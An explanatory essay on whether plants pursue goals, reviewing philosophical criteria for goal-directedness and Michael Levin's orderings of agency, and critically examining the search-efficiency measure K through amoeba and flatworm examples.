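# Agency as a Measurable Property: Goal-Directed Behaviour in Plants and Michael Levin's Hierarchy of Agency

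## What does it mean to say that a plant pursues a goal?

If someone lays a seedling on its side, its root bends over the following hours until it points down, and its shoot bends until it points up. If they turn the seedling again, both bend again. Botanists call this a tropism, which means directional growth in response to a stimulus, in this case gravity.

Biologists and philosophers agree that a root turned on its side bends back down, but they disagree about how to describe this. On one account, gravity sets off a chain of physical and chemical events that bends the root, and the explanation is complete. On another, the root has the goal of pointing down, and the chain of events is how it gets back to that position. Philosophers of biology had largely dropped talk of goals by the end of the twentieth century, but it has returned. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*,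 the biologist Michael Levin (2022) treats agency, roughly the capacity to reach a goal despite obstacles, as something that comes in degrees and that experiments have to detect.

A goal, in this sense, is the state a system works toward and returns to after a disturbance. The system need not be aware of that state.

### Set points and feedback

A thermostat is the simplest working example. Someone sets it to 20 °C, which becomes its set point, the value that a feedback system holds. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a switch turns the heating on when the reading falls below the set point and off when it rises above. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which each correction opposes the error and so reduces it. Arturo Rosenblueth and colleagues argued in 1943 that all goal-directed behaviour depends on negative feedback (recounted in Lee and McShea, 2020, *Operationalizing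 Goal Directedness*).

The thermostat turns the heating on because the room is now colder than the set temperature. This also answers the old worry that explaining an event by its goal means treating a future state as its cause.

On this model, the seedling's set point is an angle to gravity, the error is the difference between that angle and the current one, and the correction is bending. Root and shoot respond to the same pull but have opposite set points. Feedback does not explain every case of goal seeking. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people have searched for the Holy Grail, although no Grail exists to send back a signal. This problem does not arise for roots, because gravity is always present.

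### Persistence and plasticity

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James distinguished having a goal from merely moving in some direction. Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never pass around its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog rising through water. If an upturned jar full of water blocks their way, the bubbles lodge beneath it, while the frog swims back down, finds the rim and comes up outside. James described the frog's behaviour as "the fixed end, the varying means".

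He also described an experiment that physiologists of his day often cited. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter cuts off that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. Researchers can apply the same test to any organism by taking away its usual means to an end and seeing whether the end still comes about. James did not extend the idea to plants. He wrote that blind mechanism can produce useful results, and that most people suppose it produces the growth and movements of plants.

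The marine biologist E. S. Russell applied the idea of goal-directed activity to plants. In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a reprint of a chapter from 1945, Russell (2018) listed five marks of such activity. Action stops when the organism reaches the goal, and usually continues if it does not. The methods may vary, and the organism can reach the same end from different starting points. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it. Several of his examples are plants. A water-lily leaf grows up until it meets the surface of the water, then spreads out and stops, and a potato sprouting in a dark cellar sends out long white shoots.

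His most striking plant case is an experiment in which Raymond Pearl and colleagues cut away parts of the food stores of cantaloupe seedlings. The more they removed, the higher the seedlings' inherent growth rate. The seedlings were compensating in some way, but a growth rate alone does not show that they were heading for the same final size as intact ones.

Russell thought that an element of striving, usually unconscious, lay behind all this and that mechanism could not explain it. Few of his colleagues agreed. The Spectator's *Directive Behaviour* (1945), a review of his book, reported that most critical biologists had already considered his views and rejected them. His list of marks does not depend on the striving, however, and philosophers soon worked out similar ideas without it. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) required a goal-directed system to adjust its behaviour to its target, and R. B. Braithwaite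 (1953) required it to reach the target under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, combined two properties that most later authors have kept:

- Persistence means continuing toward the same goal state after a disturbance.
- Plasticity means reaching the same goal state from different starting points or by different means.

Lee and McShea illustrate persistence and plasticity with a homing torpedo. It shows persistence when the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it turns back toward the ship once they have gone. It shows plasticity by finding the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west. Similarly, the seedling resumes its old direction after a push and arrives at that direction from many different angles.

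But a root's persistence can fail outside a certain range of conditions. In *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, the plant physiologist Anthony Trewavas (2026) describes an experiment by Ma and Hasenstein on the position of the seed. When the embryo's root pointed straight up, only 25% of the roots ever grew downward. Such limits are one reason to follow Lee and McShea in treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

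Plant scientists also use "plasticity" to mean the way a plant changes its form with its surroundings, and "growth plasticity" is a clearer name for that. Trewavas gives the example of *Polygonum* seedlings from inbred lines, which grow a much larger root system and a much smaller shoot in dry soil, and broader leaves in shade. These changes alone don't show whether the seedlings have plasticity in Nagel's sense, which requires something to stay the same through the change. They would have both kinds if, for example, the bigger roots kept the water content of the leaves near a fixed value.

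### The ball in the bowl

A ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, and it ends up in the same place when released from anywhere on the rim. By the definitions above, the ball is both persistent and plastic, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. The science writer Philip Ball (2023) notes in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that a planet's orbit can likewise recover its form after a passing comet disturbs it. Nagel saw that if such cases counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would, and the term would be useless.

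He and others tried to repair the definition, but the philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, found a counterexample to each repair. One repair requires a goal-directed system to depend on at least two independent variables. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets this requirement, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. Another repair requires two independent forces to restore the goal state, as the kidneys and muscles do when they keep the water content of mammalian blood near 90%. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has two such forces. Requiring the two to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood.

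Nagel's last repair was to require that the match between disturbance and correction come from how the system is put together, not from the laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replied that the ball depends on its bowl in the same way, since it no longer comes back if the bowl is shattered. He concluded that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning value, meaning what is good for anything.

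More recent authors have not solved the problem either. Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, argues that it is difficult to analyse goal-directedness by what a system would do in other circumstances without running into counterexamples, circularity or triviality. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks that observable behaviour is not enough to determine what the goal is. In his view, either goal-directed systems share something internal, most plausibly a state that represents the goal, or human observers project goals onto nature.

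Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, also makes goals depend partly on the observer. She defines a goal by convergence, in which many starting states lead to one end state, so the end state no longer reveals where the system began. Because physical law is reversible, that information must have gone outside whatever the observer counts as the system. If the observer draws the boundary wide enough, the convergence disappears. Goals are therefore relative to a boundary, but they are not arbitrary. Once an observer counts the root as the system and the soil as its surroundings, it is a matter of fact whether many starting angles lead to one final angle.

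A biologist can compare a seedling with a ball without a perfect definition of goal pursuit. One obvious difference is that the ball goes where gravity pulls it, while the seedling's shoot grows the opposite way. The shoot can do this because the plant uses gravity as a signal, and the energy for the movement comes from the plant's own growth.

James's obstacles reveal differences between these systems that small pushes do not, which is why the definition of agency that Levin uses includes obstacles. If there is a ridge inside the bowl, a slow ball will come to rest behind it, just as the bubbles lodge under the jar. It will never roll back up to come down on the other side. The thermostat does little better, since it has no other way to warm the room if the heater breaks. The frog, however, moves away from the surface in order to reach it.

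### How a plant moves

Plants move mostly by growing, whereas animals move mostly with muscles. As Trewavas stresses, this means that most plant behaviour is development. Readers need only a little anatomy to follow the experiments.

The root cap is a thimble-shaped group of cells at the end of a root. It protects the tip as it pushes through soil and contains the cells that sense gravity. Just behind the cap is a meristem, a region of dividing cells that produces new tissue. The new cells then lengthen to many times their original size, which accounts for most of the tip's forward movement. When the cells on one side of the root lengthen more than those on the other, the root bends. Shoots also have a meristem at the tip and bend through the same kind of unequal growth.

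The plant hormone auxin controls the difference in growth between the two sides of a stem. When light falls on the stem from one side, auxin accumulates on the shaded side, the cells there elongate more, and the stem turns toward the light. Gravity also redistributes auxin, through dense, starch-filled bodies called statoliths that settle to the bottom of the sensing cells.

A plant's body is also modular. The shoot repeats one unit: a length of stem, a leaf, and a bud with its own meristem that may grow into a branch. Roots also branch repeatedly. Trewavas suggests that animals need a fixed number of limbs because they could not otherwise coordinate their movements. Plants have no fixed number of parts, and most keep adding them for as long as they live. This makes it harder to say what a plant's goal is. A newt that loses a leg regrows one leg and stops, so the end state is easy to identify,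 but an oak has no correct number of branches to return to. Each growing tip also has its own direction, so a claim that a plant pursues a goal may describe only one root tip.

### Goals, agency, thought and experience

The modern argument began with *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880), in which Charles Darwin, working with his son Francis, compared the root tip to the brain of a simple animal. Rosciglione (2026) explains in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* that Darwin meant a likeness of function, in that the tip coordinates responses as a nerve centre would. The idea was not accepted immediately, and people still argue over it, partly because the word "brain" suggests that a plant steers toward goals, is an agent, thinks, and has experiences. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

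Of the things people can mean when they say a plant pursues a goal, the claim that a root has a goal state assumes the least. The evidence for it is persistence, which means the root returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity, which means it can reach the same state from different starting points. A thermostat also meets both criteria.

Agency in Levin's sense also requires a system to reach its goal despite obstacles, which systems can do better or worse. Sonia Sultan and colleagues, whom Ball quotes, define biological agency differently, as a system's capacity to take part in its own maintenance by regulating its structures and activities. Almost any living plant meets this definition, but a thermostat doesn't, because it maintains the room's temperature and does nothing to maintain itself. Neither definition mentions conscious intention, and according to Ball's survey, biologists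 now rarely require it.

Cognition requires more than pursuing a goal. Rosciglione attributes it only to organisms that combine several signals in light of their context, select among alternative responses, use information that outlasts the stimulus, and adjust as whole organisms in ways that a simple stimulus–response description cannot capture. Researchers on animal behaviour often call behaviour "goal-directed" only when it results from a mental representation of the goal. Okasha points out that an insect flying toward a light is goal-directed for Nagel but a standard example of non-goal-directed behaviour for these researchers.

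James treated the two ideas as one, because he took varied means to a fixed end as the mark of mind. There is good evidence against inferring mind from such behaviour. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they look as if they plan the route. Okasha reports experiments in which the spider followed a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. So even a root that got around a barrier as neatly as James's frog would not necessarily be thinking.

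Phenomenal consciousness means having subjective experiences. None of the other three claims entails it. Levin writes mostly about cognitive function and says little about consciousness, and Rosciglione is willing to consider only minimal, non-conscious cognition in plants. Trewavas uses stronger language than either, calling plants intelligent and purposeful, but he defines intelligence as behaviour that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime, which a plant could show without feeling anything.

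## What is Levin's hierarchy of agency?

If agency comes in degrees, there should be some way of saying which of two systems has more of it. Levin's papers contain several. He usually writes of a continuum of agency, and someone who speaks of his hierarchy could mean any of four orderings:

- a ladder of kinds of behaviour, from passive to predictive, which he takes from a paper of 1943
- the axis of persuadability, which ranks systems by the kind of intervention that changes their behaviour most efficiently
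- the cognitive light cone, which compares the extent in space and time of the largest goals that systems can pursue
- the nesting of goal-seeking parts within goal-seeking wholes

These orderings can rank the same system differently, so saying that a plant ranks high or low means little without specifying which ordering is used.

In his 2022 paper, Levin argues that agency comes in degrees because he can find no point at which it could begin. Evolution did not produce parents with no cognition whose offspring had it, and an embryo does not acquire preferences at a single moment. Engineers can also combine living cells with robotics in any proportion, and nobody has proposed a convincing percentage at which the hybrid would start to have real goals. This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it doesn't show that everything has some agency, just as some men have no hair even though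 no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from a hairy one.

Levin also holds that whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on what it is made of or how it originated, so an agent need not have a brain or a history of evolution. His definition of agency varies slightly within the paper. In the main text, agents spend energy to reach particular states despite obstacles. In the glossary, a system has more agency the more an observer has to model its goals, preferences and abilities to predict and control it efficiently. The light cone concerns the system's abilities, while persuadability concerns what the observer has to do.

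### The 1943 ladder

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They wrote a short essay about purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces back to this work. The essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), classifies behaviour without examining the internal workings of whatever behaves. It counts any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, then divides behaviour into categories because that definition covers almost everything.

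They first divided behaviour by the source of its energy. In passive behaviour, all the energy comes from outside the object, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy itself. This distinction already separates the ball in the bowl from the seedling, whose own growth powers its bending.

Active behaviour may or may not have a goal, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else in space or time. A target-seeking torpedo has a goal in this sense, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way without moving toward any final condition.

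Goal-directed behaviour divides further according to whether signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. An amoeba following a stimulus gets this correction, but a frog striking at a fly does not, because the strike is too fast for its eyes to guide.

Prediction is at the top of the ladder. The amoeba heads for where the source is now, and nothing suggests that it works out where a moving source will be next. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and his co-authors called this first-order prediction, because the cat has to predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target.

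They used "tropisms" for the simple reactions of single-celled organisms and did not discuss plants. By their criteria, a root that corrects its angle to gravity would be in the same class as the amoeba, unless someone showed that it also predicts.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that each division in their ladder picks out one interesting feature and lumps everything else together, and that the criteria for the divisions are of different kinds. They also conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour, as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, was vague. They defended it with the example of voluntary action, in which a person lifting a glass of water chooses the purpose and the muscles follow. This is a reasonable point about people, but it doesn't help to decide whether a torpedo or an amoeba has a purpose.

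Levin uses the hierarchy as a rough scale. In *Darwin's agential materials* (2023), he argues that an organism, the parts that build it and any swarm it belongs to may each be at a different level.

### Persuadability

Persuadability ranks a system by the best method of changing what it does. Levin illustrates it with four examples.

| System | Most efficient intervention | What the person intervening must know |
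|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rebuilding the mechanism | How the mechanism works, in detail |
| Thermostat | Changing the set point | How to read and change the set point |
| Trained dog | Rewards and punishments | What the dog finds rewarding or unpleasant |
| Reasoning human | Argument | Which reasons the person would accept |

The lower a system is in the table, the less someone needs to know about its machinery to influence it, because the system itself carries out more of the steps that lead to the result. Someone who turns up a thermostat doesn't need to know whether the heater burns gas or oil, and a dog trainer doesn't need to know how a dog's brain stores what it learns.

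Levin gives the example of teaching a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from those of martial arts. An experimenter could in principle connect to individual neurons, decode what the bird sees and force it to walk to the right button. Nobody can do this today, but experimenters have used rewards to train pigeons to do the task. People trained animals for thousands of years without knowing how brains work.

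Someone who overestimates a system's agency, for example by attributing hopes to a thermostat, learns nothing useful about it. Underestimating agency is also a mistake, because someone who treats a pigeon as clockwork will never try to train it. Levin measures a system's position in the hierarchy by how much prediction and control a method gives relative to the effort and knowledge it requires. Later work by Levin and a colleague quantifies a related property, search efficiency.

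Levin's ordering differs from the 1943 ladder. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that a bloodhound on a trail makes no predictions, because it can judge from the smell only how near the source is. A machine that aims a gun at an aircraft's future position does predict, so it ranks above the trailing bloodhound on their ladder. Levin's ordering puts the bloodhound higher because a handler can train it, while nobody can train the machine unless its designer built it to learn.

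Levin wants biologists to try training methods meant for dogs on systems they normally treat as clocks. One candidate is the gene-regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off. Researchers usually assume they must alter the genes to change what such a network does. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, describe a simulated network that learned much as Pavlov's dogs did. At first, stimulating one part of the network had no effect on the output. After the experimenters stimulated it together with a second part that did drive the output, the first part could trigger the response alone.

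Levin also predicted in 2022 that rewards and punishments, such as nutrients and shocks, could train tissues to grow into particular shapes. His laboratory was then still testing this. Until this works in living tissue, the case for ranking growing tissue with the dog is weak, and his best evidence, from flatworms, supports ranking it with the thermostat.

### Why experiments decide

Levin's insistence on testing comes partly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer takes this stance when they ask what the program is trying to do, which is far easier than tracing the electrical states of its chips.

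In *Cognition all the way down* (2020), Levin and Dennett applied this way of thinking to biology. Biologists often say that a plant "wants" animals to eat its seeds and carry them to new places. If pressed, most would call this only a metaphor, as the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes in its summary of the essay. Levin and Dennett took such language more seriously and argued that cells, tissues and organisms are agents with agendas, even if unthinking ones. They did not claim that these systems are conscious.

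In the 2022 paper, Levin adds control to prediction as a test of whether to describe a system in terms of goals. The description has to help someone predict or change the system more efficiently than a simpler one would. It is not enough for it to sound natural or even to fit past behaviour.

He gives a thermos as an example of something that fails this test. Basic thermodynamics is enough to predict everything a thermos does, including keeping coffee hot and lemonade cold. Treating it as knowing which to do would not help anyone build a better one, so he attributes no agency to it. By contrast, Newton's laws alone are not enough to predict in practice where a living mouse at the top of a hill will go. An observer can predict this better with a model of where the mouse is trying to go.

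But ease of control cannot be the whole test. A driver can steer a car without knowing how the steering works, yet an ordinary car does not keep itself on course. The thermostat's dial, by contrast, sets a temperature that the thermostat then maintains when the weather changes.

Levin rejects Morgan's Canon, the usual rule in animal psychology that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one explains its behaviour. He thinks assuming too little agency is as much of an error as assuming too much, and that underestimating agency can deprive medicine of a useful method. This is a fair reason to run more experiments, but not evidence of how they will turn out.

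The test depends on what helps an observer, so its results are relative to that observer. A person who has never heard of training might think that rewiring a pigeon is the only way to change its behaviour. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept this and describe experiments on unfamiliar systems as partly an intelligence test for the experimenter. They treat calling a system cognitive as a claim about which methods of dealing with it work. Such a claim is not arbitrary, because whether training works better than rewiring is a matter of fact once the observer's tools and aims are specified.

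The glossary defines agency relative to an observer. An observer who could effortlessly track every molecule in a dog would gain nothing by treating it as an agent, so by this definition the dog would have no agency for that observer. This is odd, because the dog itself would be unchanged and would still find its way round obstacles to its food.

The thermos example is also in tension with Levin's argument from continuity. Elsewhere in the 2022 paper he writes that a minimal kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics, and he leaves open whether the scale of cognition has a true zero. Yet the thermos seems to be at zero by his own test. The two positions are compatible only if a system can have some agency that doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour, and the test could never detect such agency.

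### The cognitive light cone

The cognitive light cone compares agents by the size of their goals. Levin introduced it in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) as a diagram with time on the vertical axis and all three dimensions of space combined on the horizontal axis. The agent's present position is at the centre, and the boundary around it marks the most distant events that the agent can measure and tries to regulate. Levin borrowed the name from relativity, where a light cone contains the events that can affect, or be affected by, a given event.

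A bacterium has a tiny cognitive light cone. It follows the local concentration of sugar, and the goals of single cells generally span microns and minutes. A dog has a long memory but cares only about what is fairly close in space and time. Levin writes that nobody can get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans can plan decades ahead and sometimes try to change events across the planet. Levin drew the boundaries for animals as illustrations and did not calculate them from measurements.

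By 2022, Levin was emphasizing that the cone shows the size of an agent's goals and not the range of its senses. An animal that can see a hill ten miles away doesn't have a ten-mile cone unless its goals extend that far. He linked goals to stress, meaning a system's response to the gap between its current state and its set point. A cell can be stressed by a shortage of glucose, a regenerating limb by being too short, and a person by inequality on the other side of the world.

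Recent papers define the cone differently. Chis-Ciure and Levin define it by the scale of the goal state that a system can reliably achieve, despite external obstacles and disturbances to its own parts. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, define it by the size of the goals that a system can represent and pursue. Their human example is someone working to stabilise global food prices over the coming century. That person has an enormous cone if pursuing the goal is enough, but a much smaller one if the cone includes only what they can reliably achieve.

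Simple systems need to "represent" goals only in a weak sense. Pezzulo and Levin say that at the lowest level, the cone shows the size of the set point that a feedback system pursues, and that the system need not know what its goals are. A plant could therefore have a cone even if it has nothing like a plan.

They also say the two-axis diagram is only an approximation. Besides reach in space, memory and anticipation, the cone now covers the complexity of an agent's goals, the variety of means it has to reach them, the structure of the problems it faces and the range of other beings it takes into account. These do not always increase together. For example, a honey bee may navigate over a large area but anticipate only the near future.

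This makes the cone more realistic but less useful for ranking agents. If one agent has a greater reach in space and another a greater reach in time, neither has the larger cone overall. Weighting the dimensions would make a ranking possible, but Pezzulo and Levin propose no weights.

The time axis is also ambiguous for long-lived organisms, because it could measure how long a system maintains something or how far ahead it anticipates. In 2019, Levin gave healthy human cells a horizon of decades because together they maintain a body for up to about a hundred years. By that measure, an ancient tree could outrank a human being, and a thermostat that runs for thirty years would have a thirty-year horizon, which would be strange because it only ever corrects the present temperature. If only anticipation counts, a long life adds nothing to an organism's horizon.

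### Goal-seeking parts in goal-seeking wholes

Levin describes a body as agents inside agents. Molecular networks make up cells, cells make up tissues and organs, and these make up an organism, which may belong to a swarm or colony. He argues that the parts at each level solve problems of their own.

In one of Levin's examples, experimenters made tadpoles with eyes on their tails instead of their heads. The eyes formed normally, and their optic nerves connected to the nearby spinal cord, not directly to the brain. The tadpoles could still learn visual tasks, even though neither the eye nor the rest of the tadpole had evolved for this arrangement.

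For Levin, a collection of smaller agents counts as a larger agent only if it pursues goals, holds memories and can be rewarded and punished on a scale that none of its parts could manage. By this standard, a heap of sand is not a higher-order agent than a single grain. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the cells in its paw touch the lever and the cells in its gut receive the food. No cell does both, so the learned link between lever and food belongs to the rat as a whole.

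The whole influences its parts by changing which of their options is easiest. Levin compares this to a person who locks the refrigerator at night and hides the keys, knowing that at midnight they will be too lazy to look for them. The person then does what is easiest, which now serves their long-term goal of better health. Cells can likewise follow local chemical and electrical gradients without any information about the organ they are building. Someone who looks only at the cells will see ordinary physics at every step.

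Newt kidney tubules can reach the same form with cells of different sizes and numbers. A cross-section normally contains eight to ten cells around a central channel. When experimenters made the cells larger, fewer cells formed a tubule of the same size. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself to form the channel. This is plasticity in Nagel's sense, because the tubule reached its normal form by different means.

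The parts can also have goals that conflict with those of the whole, which is how Levin interprets cancer. Cells in a healthy tissue exchange electrical signals through gap junctions, which are channels that directly connect the insides of neighbouring cells. He suggests that when a cell is cut off from these signals, its cone shrinks from the size of an organ to the size of a cell, and it goes back to a single cell's goals of multiplying and moving wherever conditions are best.

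Two results in Levin's 2019 paper support part of this account. Changing the voltage of a particular group of cells made genetically normal pigment cells in tadpoles behave like a spreading cancer. Shifting voltage the opposite way stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These experiments are good evidence that electrical signals help to control growth, but they do not establish that the cells' goals have shrunk, since losing a signal that restrains growth would have the same effect.

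Unlike the other three orderings, nesting orders agents by which ones contain which, so it provides no basis for ranking an organ in one animal above or below a whole organism of another species.

### Tadpoles and flatworms

Levin gives the most weight to evidence from animals that build or repair their bodies, much of it from his own laboratory.

When a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new positions. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, an organ that started in the wrong place would finish in the wrong place. Levin's group tested this by making what they called Picasso tadpoles, whose facial organs were out of position. Most became largely normal frogs. The organs took routes they never take in normal development, sometimes went too far and came back, and stopped when the face was about right.

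These results rule out a fixed sequence of movements. The face reaches the same end state from different starting points, so it has plasticity. The return after overshooting looks like error correction, although a ball rolling into a bowl also overshoots and comes back. The experiment does not show whether the tadpole stores the correct arrangement, or where it would do so. Local attractions between tissues might be enough to guide each organ into place.

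The flatworm experiments come closer to finding a stored set point. A planarian is a small flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a fragment. A piece from the middle normally grows one head and one tail, and then stops. Before the head and tail grow, the worm's tissues carry a pattern of voltages, with a distinctive voltage at the end that will form a head.

Experimenters briefly changed this voltage pattern, either with drugs that act on the channels that charged particles pass through or by blocking the genes for those channels. The worm still had one head and its genes were still active in the normal places, but both ends now had the voltage of a head. When they cut out the middle of the worm, that piece grew two heads.

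They then cut the two-headed worms again in plain water, with no further treatment. The pieces grew two heads again, and kept doing so through several rounds of cutting, although nobody had changed the worms' DNA sequence. A different electrical treatment could return them to one head.

Levin concludes that the voltage pattern stores the number of heads a worm should have, which can differ from the number it has now. In terms of persuadability, the experimenters treated the worm as a thermostat. They changed the set point and let the worm build a second head, a process nobody knows how to direct cell by cell.

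The worm returns to its two-headed form after serious damage, so that form meets the test of persistence. The memory may well work by the treatment pushing the worm from one stable state to another, and Levin himself models such memories as stable states of an electrical network. A sceptic could compare this to flipping a light switch, which also stays where someone leaves it, but a light switch does not rebuild itself after damage as the worm does.

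Some such changes are temporary. Worms briefly treated with a drug that blocks gap junctions grew heads shaped like those of other flatworm species, but later remodelled them into the normal shape. The treatment temporarily altered the head shape without replacing the goal. Before claiming to have changed a set point, an experimenter therefore has to wait, damage the system again and see which state it returns to.

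### Plants in the 2022 paper

The text of the 2022 paper mentions plants only four times, always in passing. Levin lists them among the living things in which researchers have found unusual kinds of intelligence. He compares how a regenerating frog leg sprouts its toes to how a plant grows. He also notes that plants use electrical signals, and that drugs which block gap junctions can anaesthetise plants as well as animals.

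None of these remarks is about a plant reaching a goal despite an obstacle. Levin does not place plants on the axis of persuadability, and his comparisons of light cones use microbes, ticks, bees, rats, dogs and people. His framework allows for agency in plants because it requires neither a brain nor muscles, but by his own rule this is only a reason to do the experiments.

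## Can agency be given a number?

Levin's orderings rank a dog above a thermostat, but they don't show how far above, and they are little help in comparing two systems of the same kind, such as two amoebas. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a score meant to do both, called search efficiency, or K. It compares the resources a system uses to reach its goal with those a random search would use. They offer K as a measure of intelligence, and using it to measure agency takes a further step involving obstacles.

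### Problem spaces and K

K depends on the idea of a problem space, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out in 1972 to describe how people and computers solve problems with symbols. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend it to cells and tissues by writing out five parts:

- States (S) are all the configurations of the system that matter to the problem, including the starting states and the goal states.
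- Operators (O) are the elementary moves from one state to another. Each has a cost, in energy, time or some other unit.
- Constraints (C) are the moves that are physically impossible from a given state.
- Evaluation (E) is a score for how good each state is for the system, such as how close it is to a set point.
- Horizon (H) is the number of steps ahead that the system takes into account.

For a mouse in a maze, the states are the squares it can stand on, one of which contains food. The operators are single steps, and the walls block some of them. The evaluation might be the remaining distance to the food, and the horizon is how many squares ahead the mouse considers.

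K compares two average costs of getting from the start to the goal. The blind cost is the average for a random walker that picks among the permitted moves without preference. The agent cost is the average for the system itself.

K = log10(blind cost / agent cost)

If the random walker takes 5,000 steps to find the food and the mouse takes 50, the mouse is 100 times as efficient and K is 2. A K of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and a negative K means it does worse. If a task splits into independent stages, the K values of the stages add up to the K of the whole task.

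A harder problem usually raises both costs, so K partly corrects for difficulty. But Chis-Ciure and Levin write that it is "only as good as the null model", the random process used for comparison. They require the random walker to face the same constraints and costs as the system.

Even with this rule, the definition of K doesn't settle which facts about a system are constraints and which are part of its skill. A falling stone reaches the ground far sooner than a stone taking random steps through the air, so it would have a high K. Someone could avoid this by treating gravity as a constraint that permits only downward moves. The two stones would then move in the same way, and K would be 0. But a sceptic could treat an amoeba the same way, since the chemistry inside the cell also limits how it can move.

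### An amoeba following a chemical

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls toward higher concentrations of a signalling chemical, cyclic AMP. They divide the cell's outer layer into about 500 patches, which provide the states. The operators are pseudopods, temporary bulges about 3 micrometres long that the cell pushes out roughly every 15 seconds. The constraints are the outer layer's tension and the membrane's limited area, and the evaluation is energy spent per unit of distance. The horizon is only one step, because the chemical diffuses across the cell in about a third of a second.

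The calculation of K uses almost none of this and treats the cell as a point that has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths. Wandering amoebas spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a time of 15,000 to 20,000 seconds for a blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that an amoeba following the chemical takes about 100 seconds. That is 150 to 200 times faster than wandering, which gives a K of about 2.2.

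The figure of 100 seconds looks too low, because it implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute. The paper's own live-imaging figures for pseudopods imply only 12 micrometres a minute, even if each pseudopod carries the cell forward by its full length. At 10 micrometres a minute, which allows for some pseudopods pointing the wrong way, the journey takes 600 seconds. K then falls to between 1.4 and 1.5, which makes the amoeba only about 25 to 33 times faster than chance.

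The estimated time for a blind search is uncertain too. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common version of the formula would halve it, lowering K by 0.3. A larger problem is that both versions give the time a random walker takes to drift 100 micrometres in any direction, whereas the amoeba has to reach one particular patch of food. A random walker can pass close to a small patch many times without touching it.

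Suppose the patch is 20 micrometres across and lies at the centre of a dish 2 millimetres across. By the standard diffusion equation, a random walker starting 100 micrometres from the centre takes about 23 days on average to reach the patch. For an amoeba moving at 10 micrometres a minute, K would be about 3.5. A bigger dish would raise K, even though the amoeba would be no cleverer. Chis-Ciure and Levin do not make this calculation, which shows that a correct null model can raise K as well as lower it.

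The rate of wandering comes from tracking living cells, so the random walker represents an amoeba with no chemical to follow. K therefore measures how much the chemical signal helps the cell. This is worth measuring, and an experimenter could get both costs from the same cells in the same dish.

### A flatworm in barium

The second example is a planarian flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, in an experiment that Emmons-Bell and colleagues published in 2019. They kept worms in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks some of the channels that carry charged particles in and out of cells. Within three days, about 83% of the worms had lost their heads. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water, the worms had lost this tolerance, and barium destroyed their heads again within a day.

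In the tolerant heads, about 2,700 of the worm's roughly 138,000 known coding sequences were either more or less active than usual. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance depends on changing the right ten of these 2,700 together, which leaves about 5.6 × 10^27 possible sets. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells each test a new set every 30-hour division cycle. Trying every set would then take about 6 × 10^27 seconds, or 190 billion billion years. The worm took 37 days, so K is about 21.

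They call this null model extravagantly conservative, and two of its assumptions do favour random search: the search covers only genes whose activity the worm changed, and all the stem cells search at once. If the search covered all 138,000 sequences, K would be about 38.

But the null model also assumes that a set with nine of the right genes is no better than a set with none. A combination lock shows how much this matters. If the lock has ten dials of ten digits each, a thief might have to try all ten billion combinations, but would need at most 100 tries if each dial clicked at the right digit.

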